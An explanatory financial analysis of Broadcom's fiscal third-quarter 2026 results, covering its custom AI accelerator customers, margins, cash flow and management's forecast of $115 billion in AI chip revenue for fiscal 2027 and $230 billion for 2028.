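# Broadcom's fiscal third-quarter 2026 results and its forecast of $115 billion in AI chip revenue for fiscal 2027

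## Broadcom, custom AI chips and the terms of the forecast

Broadcom is an American company that designs computer chips and sells software for corporate data centers. On September 2, 2026, it published results for its fiscal third quarter, which ended on August 2. On a call with analysts that day, chief executive Hock Tan forecast that AI chip revenue would roughly double to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027, which ends in October 2027, and double again the year after. The forecast depends mainly on six customers that are moving part of their AI work onto custom chips. They might otherwise have bought more of Nvidia's general-purpose processors.

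### What Broadcom sells

Broadcom got 70 percent of its revenue in the quarter from semiconductors and the other 30 percent from infrastructure software (Broadcom, 2026). The software business centers on VMware, which Broadcom acquired. VMware's products let a business divide its own servers into virtual machines and run them as a private cloud. The semiconductor business sells radio filters for phones, chips for set-top boxes and controllers for hard disks as well as AI products, according to Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for fiscal 2025.

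The forecast is for "AI semiconductor revenue", which is only part of Broadcom's chip revenue. Management defines the category and announces the figure, which has no line of its own in the financial statements. Custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs, made up 73 percent of AI semiconductor revenue in the quarter. The rest came from AI networking, meaning the switches, lasers and related chips that connect thousands of accelerators so that they can work on one model. According to StatementDog's transcript of the September call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Charlie Kawwas, who runs the semiconductor division, told analysts that companies without Broadcom XPUs also use its Tomahawk 6 switch. Some of Broadcom's AI revenue therefore comes from data centers that use GPUs, the general-purpose accelerators whose market Nvidia dominates.

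Tan, Broadcom's president and chief executive, gives most of the detail about customers and demand, while Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, covers the finances. Thuener succeeded Kirsten Spears in June 2026, so Spears made most of the financial comments on the June call, which is recorded in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

### How a custom accelerator comes about

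An AI accelerator is a processor that performs the repetitive arithmetic of a neural network far faster than an ordinary processor. The design of a custom accelerator starts with the customer's workload: the models it will run, how much memory they need, how fast data must move between chips, and whether the chip will train models or only produce answers from finished ones, which is called inference. The customer and Broadcom turn these requirements into an architecture. Physical design then converts the logical plan into a layout of transistors and wires that a factory can manufacture. How the two companies divide this work varies by customer.

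Broadcom also contributes circuits and methods that it has developed over many projects. These include the SerDes (serializer/deserializer), which sends data between chips at very high speed, and techniques for packaging several pieces of silicon together with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. In September Tan cited these technologies as a reason Google will stay with Broadcom, but put the most weight on speed, saying that Broadcom has consistently been the fastest at taking Google's accelerators from definition to production. A customer could in principle hire its own engineers to do the same work, but experience is worth paying for because a mistake discovered late may mean another round of manufacturing and a delay of months.

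Once the design is complete, Broadcom sends it to a foundry, a step known as tape-out. Outside foundries, including Taiwan's TSMC, make most of Broadcom's wafers, and TSMC, Amkor and other contractors do most of the assembly and testing. Broadcom makes specialized parts such as lasers in its own factories, and in fiscal 2027 it plans to start making substrates, the bases that connect a packaged chip to its circuit board, in Singapore. It sells the finished chip with memory included, so part of its AI revenue passes straight through to suppliers. Thuener cited the growing memory content of XPUs as one reason gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is falling.

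It is unclear whether Broadcom sells only chips or also racks, the cabinets that hold many connected accelerators. Its annual report lists racks among its AI products. When an analyst asked about racks in June, Tan and Spears replied that the company sells "only chips". In September Tan spoke of customers asking for capacity as chips "or in some cases, even in the form of racks". This matters for the forecast because a rack contains many parts that Broadcom buys from others, so selling the same number of accelerators in racks would bring in more revenue at a lower margin.

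Nvidia decides what its GPUs will do, pays for the design and sells them to many customers, along with software that most AI developers already know. Its GPUs still run most AI workloads (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The buyer of a custom chip must pay for the design, which makes financial sense only across a very large number of chips, and must write or adapt the software. In return, it can leave out whatever its workload does not need. Tan told analysts in June that few ordinary companies attempt this, and that most demand comes from the handful of developers whose models everyone else rents. He says an XPU does the same work at half the cost of a GPU or less, but this claim needs independent evidence because Broadcom sells XPUs.

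Custom design also changes the risk for Broadcom, because a chip built around one company's models has fewer alternative buyers if that company cancels. When a GPU customer cancels, Nvidia can offer the same chips to another. Tan argues, however, that both Google's accelerators and OpenAI's can run models from other developers.

### The six customers

Tan says that six customers use or are developing XPUs with Broadcom, and he has named four. Two of them, Google and Meta, are established companies with their own large data centers. The other two, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), are frontier labs, which are younger companies that develop the most capable AI models and have relied heavily on rented computing capacity.

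| Customer | What it buys from Broadcom | Whose accelerator it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Successive generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and AI networking, under a long-term agreement | Google's |
| Anthropic | Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, in 2026, and TPU v8i from 2027 | Google's |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, its first custom accelerator, with later generations in development | OpenAI's |
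| Meta | Three generations of its MTIA accelerators by the end of 2027, and networking | Meta's |
| Two unnamed customers | XPUs, with first shipments expected in late 2026 | Not disclosed |

Unlike Broadcom's other custom-chip customers, Anthropic did not commission the chip it buys. Google developed the TPU with Broadcom for its own services, and Anthropic now runs its models on the same design. In June, Tan said Broadcom was providing Anthropic with both the chips and the computing capacity, correcting an analyst who had described the chips as merely backstopping a deal. Management therefore counts these sales as Anthropic's demand, not Google's. This risks counting the same TPUs twice, and in September Blayne Curtis of the investment bank Jefferies asked whether the 10 gigawatts that Tan expected for Anthropic in 2028 overlapped with the figure for Google. Tan answered that the 10 gigawatts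 were "just for Anthropic".

According to Tan, four of the six customers can fund their purchases themselves. For Anthropic and OpenAI, Broadcom has worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to set up outside financing, and has taken on some of the risk.

Each customer on so short a list is important. Broadcom estimated in its annual report that its five largest end customers accounted for about 40 percent of revenue in fiscal 2025, when AI chips were a much smaller part of the business. It warned that losing any one of them could cause material harm. Tan sees an advantage in having so few customers, telling analysts that coordinating wafers, memory, substrates and building sites is hard enough that "I'm so glad we have only six customers to deal with."

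### Fiscal years and gigawatts

Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to October 31. Fiscal 2026 ended on November 1, 2026, and its third quarter ran from May 4 to August 2. Fiscal 2027 runs from November 2, 2026 to October 31, 2027, and fiscal 2028 from November 1, 2027 to October 29, 2028. As of December 6, 2026, Broadcom is five weeks into fiscal 2027 and has not reported any results for it. The results due on December 9 will cover the fourth quarter and full year of fiscal 2026 (EconoTimes, *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results*, 2026).

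Customers' plans for 2027 are hard to compare with Broadcom's forecast. A customer that says it will install chips "in 2027" usually means the calendar year, but anything Broadcom ships in November or December 2027 will count toward fiscal 2028. At the average monthly pace that $115 billion implies, two months of shipments come to about $19 billion. Management expects shipments to grow through the year, so the total for those two months is probably larger.

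Broadcom and its customers describe those plans in gigawatts, or billions of watts, of electric power. Chips change so much from one generation to the next that the number of chips is a poor measure of a plan's size. Suppose, for illustration, that an accelerator and its share of the cooling and networking draw two kilowatts. A one-gigawatt site can then power 500,000 accelerators. If the next generation draws four kilowatts, the same site can power only 250,000, though each does more work. The power supply stays fixed while the chips change, and it is also one of the things that take longest to obtain, so a company planning a data center starts from it.

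A gigawatt is still a loose measure of business for Broadcom. The useful computation a customer gets from it depends on how efficient the chips are, and Broadcom's share of the customer's spending can vary. Shipment and deployment also happen at different times. Tan told analysts that the chips for a site may be ready before the building and its power supply, and that Broadcom allowed for this by setting its revenue forecast below what the customers' combined gigawatts would suggest.

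### Revenue, guidance, outlook, orders and "line of sight"

Some of management's figures are much more binding than others, and reported revenue is the firmest. According to Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to May 3, the company records a sale when control of the product passes to the customer, which for most products happens in Penang, Malaysia. A chip can therefore count as revenue before anyone has installed it.

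Guidance is management's estimate for the coming quarter. Broadcom calls it "only an estimate" of what it believes, as of the publication date, is achievable, and does not commit to updating it. Still, by the time the company gives guidance, the quarter has usually begun and many of the chips are already in production.

"Outlook" here means the longer estimate, for fiscal 2027 and 2028, and "guidance" means the quarterly one. Management uses the two words interchangeably. The September press release prints the quarterly estimate under the heading "Business Outlook", and Tan called the two-year figures "guidance". The release contains no AI revenue figure beyond the fourth quarter. Tan and Thuener gave the $115 billion and $230 billion figures on the call, and Thuener said the company does not intend to update them every quarter. If management leaves them unchanged on December 9, that will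 therefore be weak evidence for or against the forecast. Millward (2026) reported in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Tan called the estimate "a carefully structured outlook" and tied it to the availability of data center sites and supplies.

In the quarter that ended May 3, Broadcom took in more than $30 billion of AI orders and shipped $10.8 billion. Tan said that customers were ordering early because of long lead times, and that some of the delivery dates were only hoped for. Broadcom's quarterly report gives a stricter measure, "remaining performance obligations," which counts only firmly committed amounts. These totaled $164.6 billion on May 3, including a long-term contract for custom accelerators signed that quarter. Broadcom expected about 30 percent of the total, or some $49 billion, to become revenue within twelve months. AI sales could be higher or lower than these figures, because the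 measure includes software and excludes contracts that customers may cancel at will and those with an original term of a year or less.

On the June call, Tan distinguished orders from expectations. Broadcom expected Meta to deploy 3 gigawatts through 2028 and had received an order for the first gigawatt. OpenAI had committed by contract to 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, as part of an agreement for 10 gigawatts by 2029. The two unnamed customers had placed purchase orders worth $6 billion.

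"Line of sight" is weaker than any of these and has no accounting definition. Tan uses it for demand that Broadcom can identify from its work with a customer, whether or not a contract exists. In September he applied it to Anthropic's 10 gigawatts in 2028, to OpenAI's "over 5 gigawatts" in the same year and to the whole $230 billion for fiscal 2028. Tan also said that Broadcom had "secured the supply" for fiscal 2027 and 2028. The quarterly report partly supports this. On May 3 Broadcom had binding commitments to buy $55.2 billion of goods and services, mostly inventory, in fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028. Management has therefore committed a great deal of money on the basis of its expectations, but these commitments don't oblige any customer to take the chips.

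### The headline figures and the evidence that bears on them

Total revenue in the third quarter was $29.6 billion, 86 percent more than a year earlier. For AI chips alone, management has given these figures:

| Period | AI semiconductor revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of fiscal 2026 | $16.7 billion | Reported |
| Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 | $21.7 billion | Guidance |
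| Fiscal 2026 | About $58 billion | Three reported quarters plus guidance |
| Fiscal 2027 | About $115 billion | Outlook |
| Fiscal 2028 | $230 billion | Outlook, resting on "line of sight" |

The first row is management's figure for a finished quarter, and on December 9 management should replace the estimates in the next two rows with final figures. The financial statements set only an upper limit on these amounts, because they give total semiconductor revenue. The evidence for fiscal 2027 and 2028 is indirect. Contracts and orders show how much customers have committed to buy. Chip specifications and tests help show whether those customers have good reason to prefer XPUs to GPUs, and financing documents help show whether Anthropic and OpenAI can raise the money. Suppliers' capacity and construction progress are evidence about timing. Share prices and analysts' estimates reflect how outsiders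 weigh all of this, but many of those outsiders rely on Tan for much of what they know about each customer's plans, as the public does.

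## What the accounts show for May to July 2026

Broadcom's revenue in the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026 was $29.591 billion, up $13.6 billion, or 86 percent, from a year earlier. AI chips accounted for about $11.5 billion of the increase. Total revenue was slightly above the $29.36 billion that analysts expected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026). In its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Broadcom (2026) called the results unaudited, which means that no outside auditor has given an opinion on them. The auditors give an opinion only on the results for the full fiscal year.

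### Where the growth came from

The segment totals below come from Broadcom's September release. The figures for AI and other chips add up to slightly more than the segment total because Broadcom rounds them.

| | Revenue, quarter to August 2 | Change from a year earlier | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $20,839 million | +127% | +39% |
| of which AI | $16.7 billion | +221% | +54% |
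| of which other chips | $4.2 billion | +5% | Flat |
| Infrastructure software | $8,752 million | +29% | +22% |
| Total | $29,591 million | +86% | +33% |

XPUs made up 73 percent of AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion, which leaves about $4.5 billion for AI networking. Two growth rates that Tan gave are consistent with this split, provided he was measuring shipments in dollars. According to StatementDog's transcript, XPU shipments were more than 3.5 times those of a year earlier, and AI networking revenue was more than 2.5 times as high. Those multiples imply at most $3.5 billion of XPU revenue and at most $1.8 billion of networking revenue in the year-earlier quarter. The sum, $5.3 billion, is close to the $5.2 billion implied by the 221 percent growth in AI revenue. Broadcom doesn't publish the number of chips it sells or their prices, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came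 from selling more chips and how much from selling more expensive ones.

Relabeling ordinary switches or lasers as AI products cannot explain much of this growth, although management decides what counts as AI and could in principle raise the figure that way. Broadcom's other chips brought in only about $4.0 billion a year earlier, and their sales have since risen slightly. The additional $11.7 billion of chip revenue is in the segment total, which the full-year audit will cover.

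The software figure needs more caution because revenue grew 29 percent over the year, while annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force, grew only 15 percent. The two can diverge because, under accounting rules, Broadcom records the license part of a software contract as revenue at once when the customer has no right to cancel at will, even if the contract runs for years. In its quarterly report for the period to May 3, Broadcom put this upfront license revenue at $1,964 million, more than a quarter of software revenue, and warned that the mix of contracts makes software revenue vary from quarter to quarter. Some of the $1.6 billion jump in software revenue between May and August probably reflects the timing of contracts. Management expects no further rise in the fourth quarter.

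Software produced 30 percent of revenue but about 37 percent of operating income, before the costs that Broadcom does not assign to either segment. The income share is based on the software operating margin of about 84 percent that Thuener reported.

### Two measures of operating income

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of production, research, selling and administration, before interest and tax. Broadcom reports one figure under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules that bind American public companies, and a second, "non-GAAP" figure. The non-GAAP figure leaves out several costs that management considers unrepresentative of the underlying business, and executives mostly use it when they talk to analysts. Broadcom reconciles the two as follows.

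| Millions of dollars | Quarter to August 2, 2026 | Quarter to August 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP operating income | 15,955 | 5,887 |
| Add amortization of acquired intangible assets | 2,006 | 2,026 |
| Add stock-based pay | 2,019 | 2,322 |
| Add restructuring and other charges | 115 | 213 |
| Add acquisition-related costs | 0 | 7 |
| Non-GAAP operating income | 20,095 | 10,455 |

Amortization spreads the price of acquired technology and customer relationships over the years Broadcom expects to use them. Shareholders have already paid for those assets, and selling more accelerators does not increase the charge. Excluding it is reasonable when measuring what the AI business earns as it grows, but not when judging whether acquisitions such as VMware were worth their price.

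Excluding stock-based pay is harder to justify. Broadcom pays its engineers partly in shares, which uses no cash but reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. In the August quarter, stock awards made up $1,344 million of Broadcom's $2,895 million GAAP research and development expense. The non-GAAP figure therefore omits nearly half the cost of the research its chip business depends on. Counting stock pay as a cost while keeping the other adjustments would reduce operating income from 68 percent of revenue to 61 percent, or $18.1 billion.

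The cost of stock awards may well rise. In the spring of 2025, Broadcom granted two years of awards at once instead of the usual one. Accounting rules base an award's cost on its value on the day it is granted, and the awards outstanding in May 2026 had an average value of about $140 a share when granted. Broadcom's shares closed at $347.01 on November 13, 2026, according to Equibles' *AVGO · Broadcom Inc* (2026). If the company returns to annual grants in 2027 and grants as many shares as before, each share would cost it more than twice as much at that price.

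GAAP operating income rose 171 percent from a year earlier, while non-GAAP operating income, which is higher because it excludes some costs, rose 92 percent. GAAP income grew faster because those excluded costs fell from $4.6 billion to $4.1 billion while revenue nearly doubled. Earnings per share were $2.68 under GAAP and $3.32 on the non-GAAP basis, which also assumes a higher tax bill.

### The fall in gross margin

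Broadcom's non-GAAP gross margin was 75.0 percent, down 2.1 percentage points from the previous quarter and 3.4 points from a year earlier.

Thuener at first gave a misleading account of the chip business. In prepared remarks, Thuener put the semiconductor segment's gross margin at about 76 percent. Later in the call, while answering a question from Vivek Arya of Bank of America, Thuener corrected this to about 67 percent. The first figure could not have been right. Software had a gross margin of 94 percent, and a company-wide average of 75 percent can't be lower than the margins of both segments. Applying each figure to reported revenue shows how far apart they are:

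| | If the chip margin was 76% | If the chip margin was 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on chips | $15,838 million | $13,962 million |
| Gross profit on software, at 94% | $8,227 million | $8,227 million |
| Total gross profit | $24,065 million | $22,189 million |
| Company gross margin | 81.3% | 75.0% |

Broadcom reported non-GAAP gross profit of $22,191 million. Thuener's other figures for the segment also point to a gross margin of 67 percent, the sum of a 61 percent operating margin and operating expenses of 6 percent of revenue.

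The correction turns an apparent improvement into a decline. Based on the costs in Broadcom's quarterly report, the chip segment's gross margin was 69.5 percent in the May quarter. If the segment had kept that margin in the August quarter, the company's overall gross margin would have fallen only to about 76.8 percent, so most of the overall decline came from the chip segment's lower margin. Chip revenue rose by $5.8 billion between the two quarters, nearly all of it from AI, while production costs rose by about $2.3 billion. The added revenue therefore had a gross margin of roughly 60 percent.

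Thuener attributed the decline to the growing share of XPUs in sales and to the memory they contain. Suppose a chip costs $33 to make and sells for $100, and Broadcom adds $20 of memory and raises the price by $20. Gross profit stays at $67, but gross margin falls from 67 percent to 56 percent. Broadcom does not disclose its markup on memory, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

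Over the full year, however, the company's gross margin fell because software, which has a far higher margin than chips, went from 43 percent of revenue to 30 percent. The chip segment's operating margin rose by 4.4 points and its operating expenses by 22 percent, which together imply that its gross margin was already about 67 or 68 percent in August 2025. One quarter's decline in the chip margin is therefore weak evidence of a lasting trend, although management forecasts a further fall in the company's margin for the fourth quarter.

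Software contracts, rather than lower XPU production costs, pushed the company's gross margin above the 74 percent that management had forecast. If software revenue had stayed at its level in the quarter that ended in May, the margin would have been about 73.9 percent.

### Operating margin and Tan's advice

Non-GAAP operating margin rose from 65.5 percent to 67.9 percent over the year, although gross margin fell by 3.4 points. Non-GAAP operating expenses grew only from $2,044 million to $2,096 million, and fell from 12.8 percent to 7.1 percent of revenue. That 5.7-point drop more than offset the decline in gross margin.

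Cuts in software helped keep total operating expenses flat. Chip expenses rose 22 percent over the year to about $1.2 billion, so software expenses must have fallen. In the May quarter, research spending likewise rose 18 percent in chips and fell 11 percent in software. Stock-based pay does not change this conclusion, because the part counted in operating expenses also fell.

Asked how more memory would affect margins in 2027 and 2028, Thuener said Broadcom forecasts gross margin only one quarter ahead. Tan then told the analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin, which management expects to sustain.

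Tan has a point, since selling memory at cost lowers Broadcom's gross margin percentage without lowering its gross profit, which rose 78 percent over the year.

The advice is less sound for the future, because Broadcom has already made most of the savings that the advice relies on. With operating expenses at 7 percent of revenue, even eliminating them would add only 7 points to operating margin. Broadcom's fourth-quarter guidance is for a gross margin of 73 percent and an operating margin of 66 percent, both about two points lower than in the August quarter.

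A rough calculation shows that Broadcom has little room for lower gross margins in fiscal 2027. If AI revenue reaches $115 billion and other chips and software stay at their current annual rates of about $17 billion and $35 billion, total revenue will be $167 billion. The calculation also assumes that operating expenses stay at their current annual rate of $8.4 billion, which is generous given how many chips Broadcom has in development. An operating margin of 66 percent would then require a gross margin of about 71 percent for the company and about 65 percent for the chip segment. The segment's gross margin was 67 percent in the quarter that ended in August, but only about 60 percent on the revenue added since the quarter that ended in May.

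Gross margin would also be the first figure to show any weakness in Broadcom's bargaining position. It would fall if a large customer won a lower price or if Broadcom absorbed part of a rise in memory costs, just as it does when Broadcom passes memory through at cost. The published figures do not separate these causes. On $115 billion of revenue, each percentage point of gross margin is worth $1.15 billion of gross profit a year, so estimating the profit from the forecast revenue still requires an estimate of gross margin.

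### Cash, inventory and debt

Broadcom generated $14,197 million in cash from operations in the August quarter and spent $532 million on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of $13,665 million, or 46 percent of revenue. That was slightly more than GAAP net income of $13,088 million, so there is little sign that Broadcom was reporting profits without collecting the cash. However, stock-based pay helps free cash flow because Broadcom pays it in shares instead of cash.

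The balance sheet grew along with sales:

| Billions of dollars | November 2, 2025 | May 3, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 16.2 | 19.6 | 24.0 |
| Receivables | 7.1 | 10.8 | 13.7 |
| Inventory | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Accounts payable | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Debt | 65.1 | 64.9 | 59.4 |

Broadcom's receivables, the amounts it has billed customers but not yet collected, nearly doubled in nine months, which would be a warning if sales had not also surged. They equaled about 42 days of revenue in August, down from 44 in May, so customers were not taking longer to pay. Broadcom also sells some receivables to financial institutions, which brings in cash early and removes them from the balance sheet. It sold $600 million in the May quarter, down from $1,750 million a year earlier, so at least up to May it was relying less on this practice.

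Broadcom's inventory rose by only $0.2 billion in the third quarter, even though the company expected to sell far more in the fourth. Its fourth-quarter guidance implies production costs of about $9.4 billion, roughly twice the inventory on hand. Most of what Broadcom planned to sell by November 1 therefore still had to arrive from suppliers or go through production.

In May, Broadcom had $55.2 billion in binding purchase commitments for fiscal 2027, excluding agreements with a year or less left to run. If the chip segment brings in $132 billion that year, as in the calculation above, its products would cost about $44 billion to make at the August gross margin, some $11 billion less than the commitments. Some of the purchases may be for products to be sold in fiscal 2028, when Broadcom expects AI revenue to double again. If they all went into products sold in fiscal 2027, the chip segment's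 gross margin would be no more than about 58 percent. The commitments are therefore a further, though inconclusive, reason to expect lower margins.

Debt is a smaller concern. Broadcom repaid $5.6 billion during the quarter and another $1.5 billion soon after. It also paid $3.1 billion in dividends but bought back no shares, having spent $8.5 billion on buybacks in the first half of the year. Debt minus cash was about $35 billion, less than the free cash flow Broadcom would generate in nine months at the third quarter's rate. GAAP operating income was about twenty times interest expense. The debt figure excludes Broadcom's promises to cover certain customers' lease payments if they default.

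### How much depends on a few customers

Broadcom does not name its customers when it reports how concentrated its sales are. In the quarter to May 3, one distributor accounted for 42 percent of revenue, or about $9.3 billion, compared with 29 percent a year earlier. Because a distributor delivers products to others, this figure shows whom Broadcom bills, not who uses the chips. Broadcom estimated that its five largest end customers, through all sales channels, accounted for about 45 percent of revenue, up from 40 percent. These figures are for the quarter before the third-quarter results, and Broadcom filed its report for the August quarter on September 10, according to Equibles.

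The distributor's purchases grew by about $5 billion over the year to May, while AI revenue grew by about $6.4 billion. A large part of the AI business probably goes through this distributor, although Broadcom has not said so. AI's share of revenue rose from about 29 percent to 49 percent over the same year, while the five largest customers' share rose much less. This may be because the top five already included a large buyer of other products, such as phone chips, whose purchases grew more slowly, or because Broadcom also sells AI networking to companies outside its six XPU customers.

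The breakdown of revenue by region does not clearly show who the buyers are either. Broadcom assigns sales mainly by where it ships the goods, and 66 percent of revenue in the May quarter fell under Asia Pacific, although all four XPU customers that Tan has named are American. Broadcom also does not publish sales for each end customer. Tan expects Anthropic to overtake Google as the largest XPU customer in 2027, but investors cannot confirm this from the accounts unless Broadcom discloses more.

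## What management forecast, and how its earlier forecasts fared

Broadcom's published accounts end on August 2, 2026, so all later figures are management's estimates. For the quarter that ended on November 1, management forecast revenue of $34.8 billion, 93 percent more than a year earlier. It expected AI chips to account for $5.0 billion of the $5.2 billion increase over the previous quarter.

| | August quarter, reported | November quarter, guidance |
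|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $16.7 billion | $21.7 billion |
| Other chips | $4.2 billion | About $4.3 billion |
| Software | $8.8 billion | About $8.7 billion |
| Total revenue | $29.6 billion | About $34.8 billion |
| Gross margin | 75.0% | About 73% |
| Operating margin | 67.9% | About 66% |
| Capital spending | $0.5 billion | $1.4 billion |

Broadcom published its forecasts for total revenue, AI revenue and operating margin in its press release, and Tan and Thuener gave the rest on the call. Thuener told analysts to expect a tax rate of about 16 percent and about 4.94 billion shares. If interest costs don't change, those figures imply non-GAAP earnings of about $3.80 a share, up from $3.32 in the August quarter.

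### The outlook to 2028

Tan raised the forecast of AI revenue for fiscal 2026 from $56 billion to $58 billion. He forecast about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028, and said Broadcom was "very much on target" to earn more than $30 a share in fiscal 2028.

According to StatementDog, Tan said that for 2027 Broadcom had "secured the supply to again double AI revenue to approximately $115 billion", and added, "Our demand actually exceeds this outlook." Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reported the supply claim in the same terms. Tan said Broadcom had also "secured the supply to meet" its 2028 outlook. This was new since June, when, according to MarketBeat, he said Broadcom had supply in hand for 2026 and 2027 and was "working on 2028 and 2029 right now."

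Tan limited the forecast to $115 billion both because supply is limited and because customers might not install additional chips on time. Some of the excess demand is therefore for chips that customers might not yet be able to use, so $115 billion is not as close to a minimum as it would be if supply were the only limit. Tan said "we try to be conservative" and that Broadcom would raise the forecast if it could expand its supply.

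Tan later added the forecasts for the two years and rounded the total up from $345 billion to $350 billion. In StatementDog's transcript, he says with a high degree of confidence that Broadcom "won't" ship that amount. This is almost certainly a transcription error, because Tan was defending the forecast at the time, and Millward quotes the same sentence with "will".

Management's policy is not to update the two-year figures every quarter, but it could still change them. In June, Tan similarly said Broadcom was not trying to give new guidance for 2027 every quarter, and he left the forecast at "in excess of $100 billion". Three months later, Broadcom gave the more precise figure of $115 billion.

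The $115 billion forecast was close to what Tan had already implied in June, when he said 2027 would be "in the range of 2x" 2026. Doubling the June forecast of $56 billion for 2026 gives $112 billion. The $58 billion forecast for fiscal 2026 was also close to what he had implied in June. He predicted then that AI revenue in the second half of the year would be double the first half's roughly $19 billion, which gives about $57 billion for the year. The main addition in September was a figure for fiscal 2028.

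The outlook also covers AI networking, which Tan expects to grow as fast as accelerators (XPUs) over the next few years. To keep its August-quarter share of AI revenue, 27 percent, networking would have to bring in about $31 billion in fiscal 2027 and $62 billion in fiscal 2028. It has lately grown more slowly than that would require. Networking revenue rose from about $4.3 billion in the May quarter, almost 40 percent of AI revenue, to only about $4.5 billion in the August quarter, while XPU revenue nearly doubled. Tan had warned in June that 40 percent was about as high as networking's share would go and that 30 percent was more normal.

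### How fast AI revenue would have to grow

Tan described both years as a doubling, but the one in fiscal 2027 is easier to achieve because AI revenue grew so quickly during fiscal 2026 that the year's total understates the level revenue had reached by year-end. Four quarters at $21.7 billion would bring in $87 billion, and the $115 billion forecast for fiscal 2027 is only about a third more than that.

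If AI revenue grows by the same percentage in each quarter of a fiscal year, it would have to grow about 11.6 percent a quarter from $21.7 billion to total $115 billion in fiscal 2027. That would bring it to $33.6 billion in the last quarter of that year. AI revenue would then have to grow about 23 percent a quarter to total $230 billion over the following four quarters.

| Fiscal quarter | AI revenue on this path | Increase over the previous quarter |
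|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2026 (guidance) | $21.7 billion | $5.0 billion |
| First of 2027 | $24.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Second of 2027 | $27.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Third of 2027 | $30.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Fourth of 2027 | $33.6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| First of 2028 | $41.2 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Second of 2028 | $50.6 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Third of 2028 | $62.0 billion | $11.5 billion |
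| Fourth of 2028 | $76.1 billion | $14.1 billion |

The fiscal 2027 forecast implies that growth in AI revenue will slow markedly. AI revenue grew by an average of about 35 percent a quarter from the last quarter of fiscal 2025 to the last quarter of fiscal 2026, using Broadcom's guidance for the latter. On the path above, no quarter of fiscal 2027 would add as many dollars as Broadcom added in the August quarter alone. Growth would then have to speed up again, and by the end of fiscal 2028 quarterly AI chip revenue would be about three and a half times what Broadcom expected for the last quarter of fiscal 2026.

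Growth will not be this even. Tan said in June that more of 2027's shipments would come in the second half, which would make the start of the year look weak and reduce the growth needed in 2028. If revenue reached $37 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2027, for example, it would need to grow about 18 percent a quarter in fiscal 2028. That is lower than 23 percent but still well above the rate for 2027.

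The two forecasts are also hard to reconcile with steady growth. Constant growth of about 15 percent a quarter for two years would produce the same $345 billion total, but split into about $125 billion in fiscal 2027 and $220 billion in fiscal 2028, rather than $115 billion and $230 billion. Either management has set the 2027 figure low, or it expects something to delay some shipments from 2027 to 2028. Tan's remarks about supply and unfinished data centers fit both explanations.

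### Whether $230 billion would yield $30 a share

Broadcom earned $3.32 a share on a non-GAAP basis in the August quarter, or a little over $13 at an annual rate, so $30 is well over twice the current level. Tan did not say which measure of earnings he meant.

If AI revenue is $230 billion and the other two businesses stay at their August rates, about $17 billion for other chips and $35 billion for software, total revenue is $282 billion. Earnings of $30 a share on 4.94 billion shares come to $148 billion after tax, or $176 billion before tax at a 16 percent tax rate. Adding back net interest of about $2.4 billion a year gives operating income of roughly $179 billion, about 63 percent of revenue.

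If revenue meets the forecast, Broadcom could reach the earnings target of $30 a share with a margin below the 66 percent that management forecast for the November quarter. At 66 percent, earnings would be about $31 a share, and AI revenue could fall about $11 billion short of the forecast before earnings dropped to $30.

The allowance for lower margins is still smaller than it appears. If existing chip revenue keeps the August quarter's gross margin of 67 percent and all further revenue earns about 60 percent, as the revenue added since May did, the chip segment's gross margin would average a little over 62 percent in fiscal 2028. If operating expenses also stayed at $8.4 billion a year, earnings would be almost exactly $30 a share. But Broadcom is unlikely to triple its chip revenue without spending more on research, and every extra $5 billion of annual expenses would reduce earnings by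 about 85 cents a share.

If software revenue grew by 10 percent a year for two years at its present operating margin, it would add about a dollar to earnings per share. Share buybacks would also raise earnings per share, since the count of 4.94 billion shares assumes none. On balance, the $30 target looks consistent with $230 billion of AI revenue, but it is not independent evidence for that figure. If AI revenue reached only $180 billion in fiscal 2028, a 63 percent operating margin would yield about $24 a share.

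### Earlier forecasts for whole years

Management's long-range estimates have risen steadily since late 2024, but they have measured different things.

| Date | What management said | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Three customers would create a market of $60–90 billion in fiscal 2027 | Management now forecasts about $115 billion of its own revenue, from more customers |
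| Mid-2025 | AI revenue might grow 60–70% in fiscal 2026 | Management now expects growth of 186% |
| December 2025 | AI orders of $73 billion, to ship within 18 months | Management expects to ship $58 billion in the first 12 |
| March 2026 | AI revenue above $100 billion in fiscal 2027 | Management repeated this in June |
| June 2026 | $56 billion in fiscal 2026, above $100 billion in 2027 | Management raised both in September |
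| September 2026 | $58 billion, about $115 billion and $230 billion in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028 | Results for fiscal 2026 are due on December 9 |

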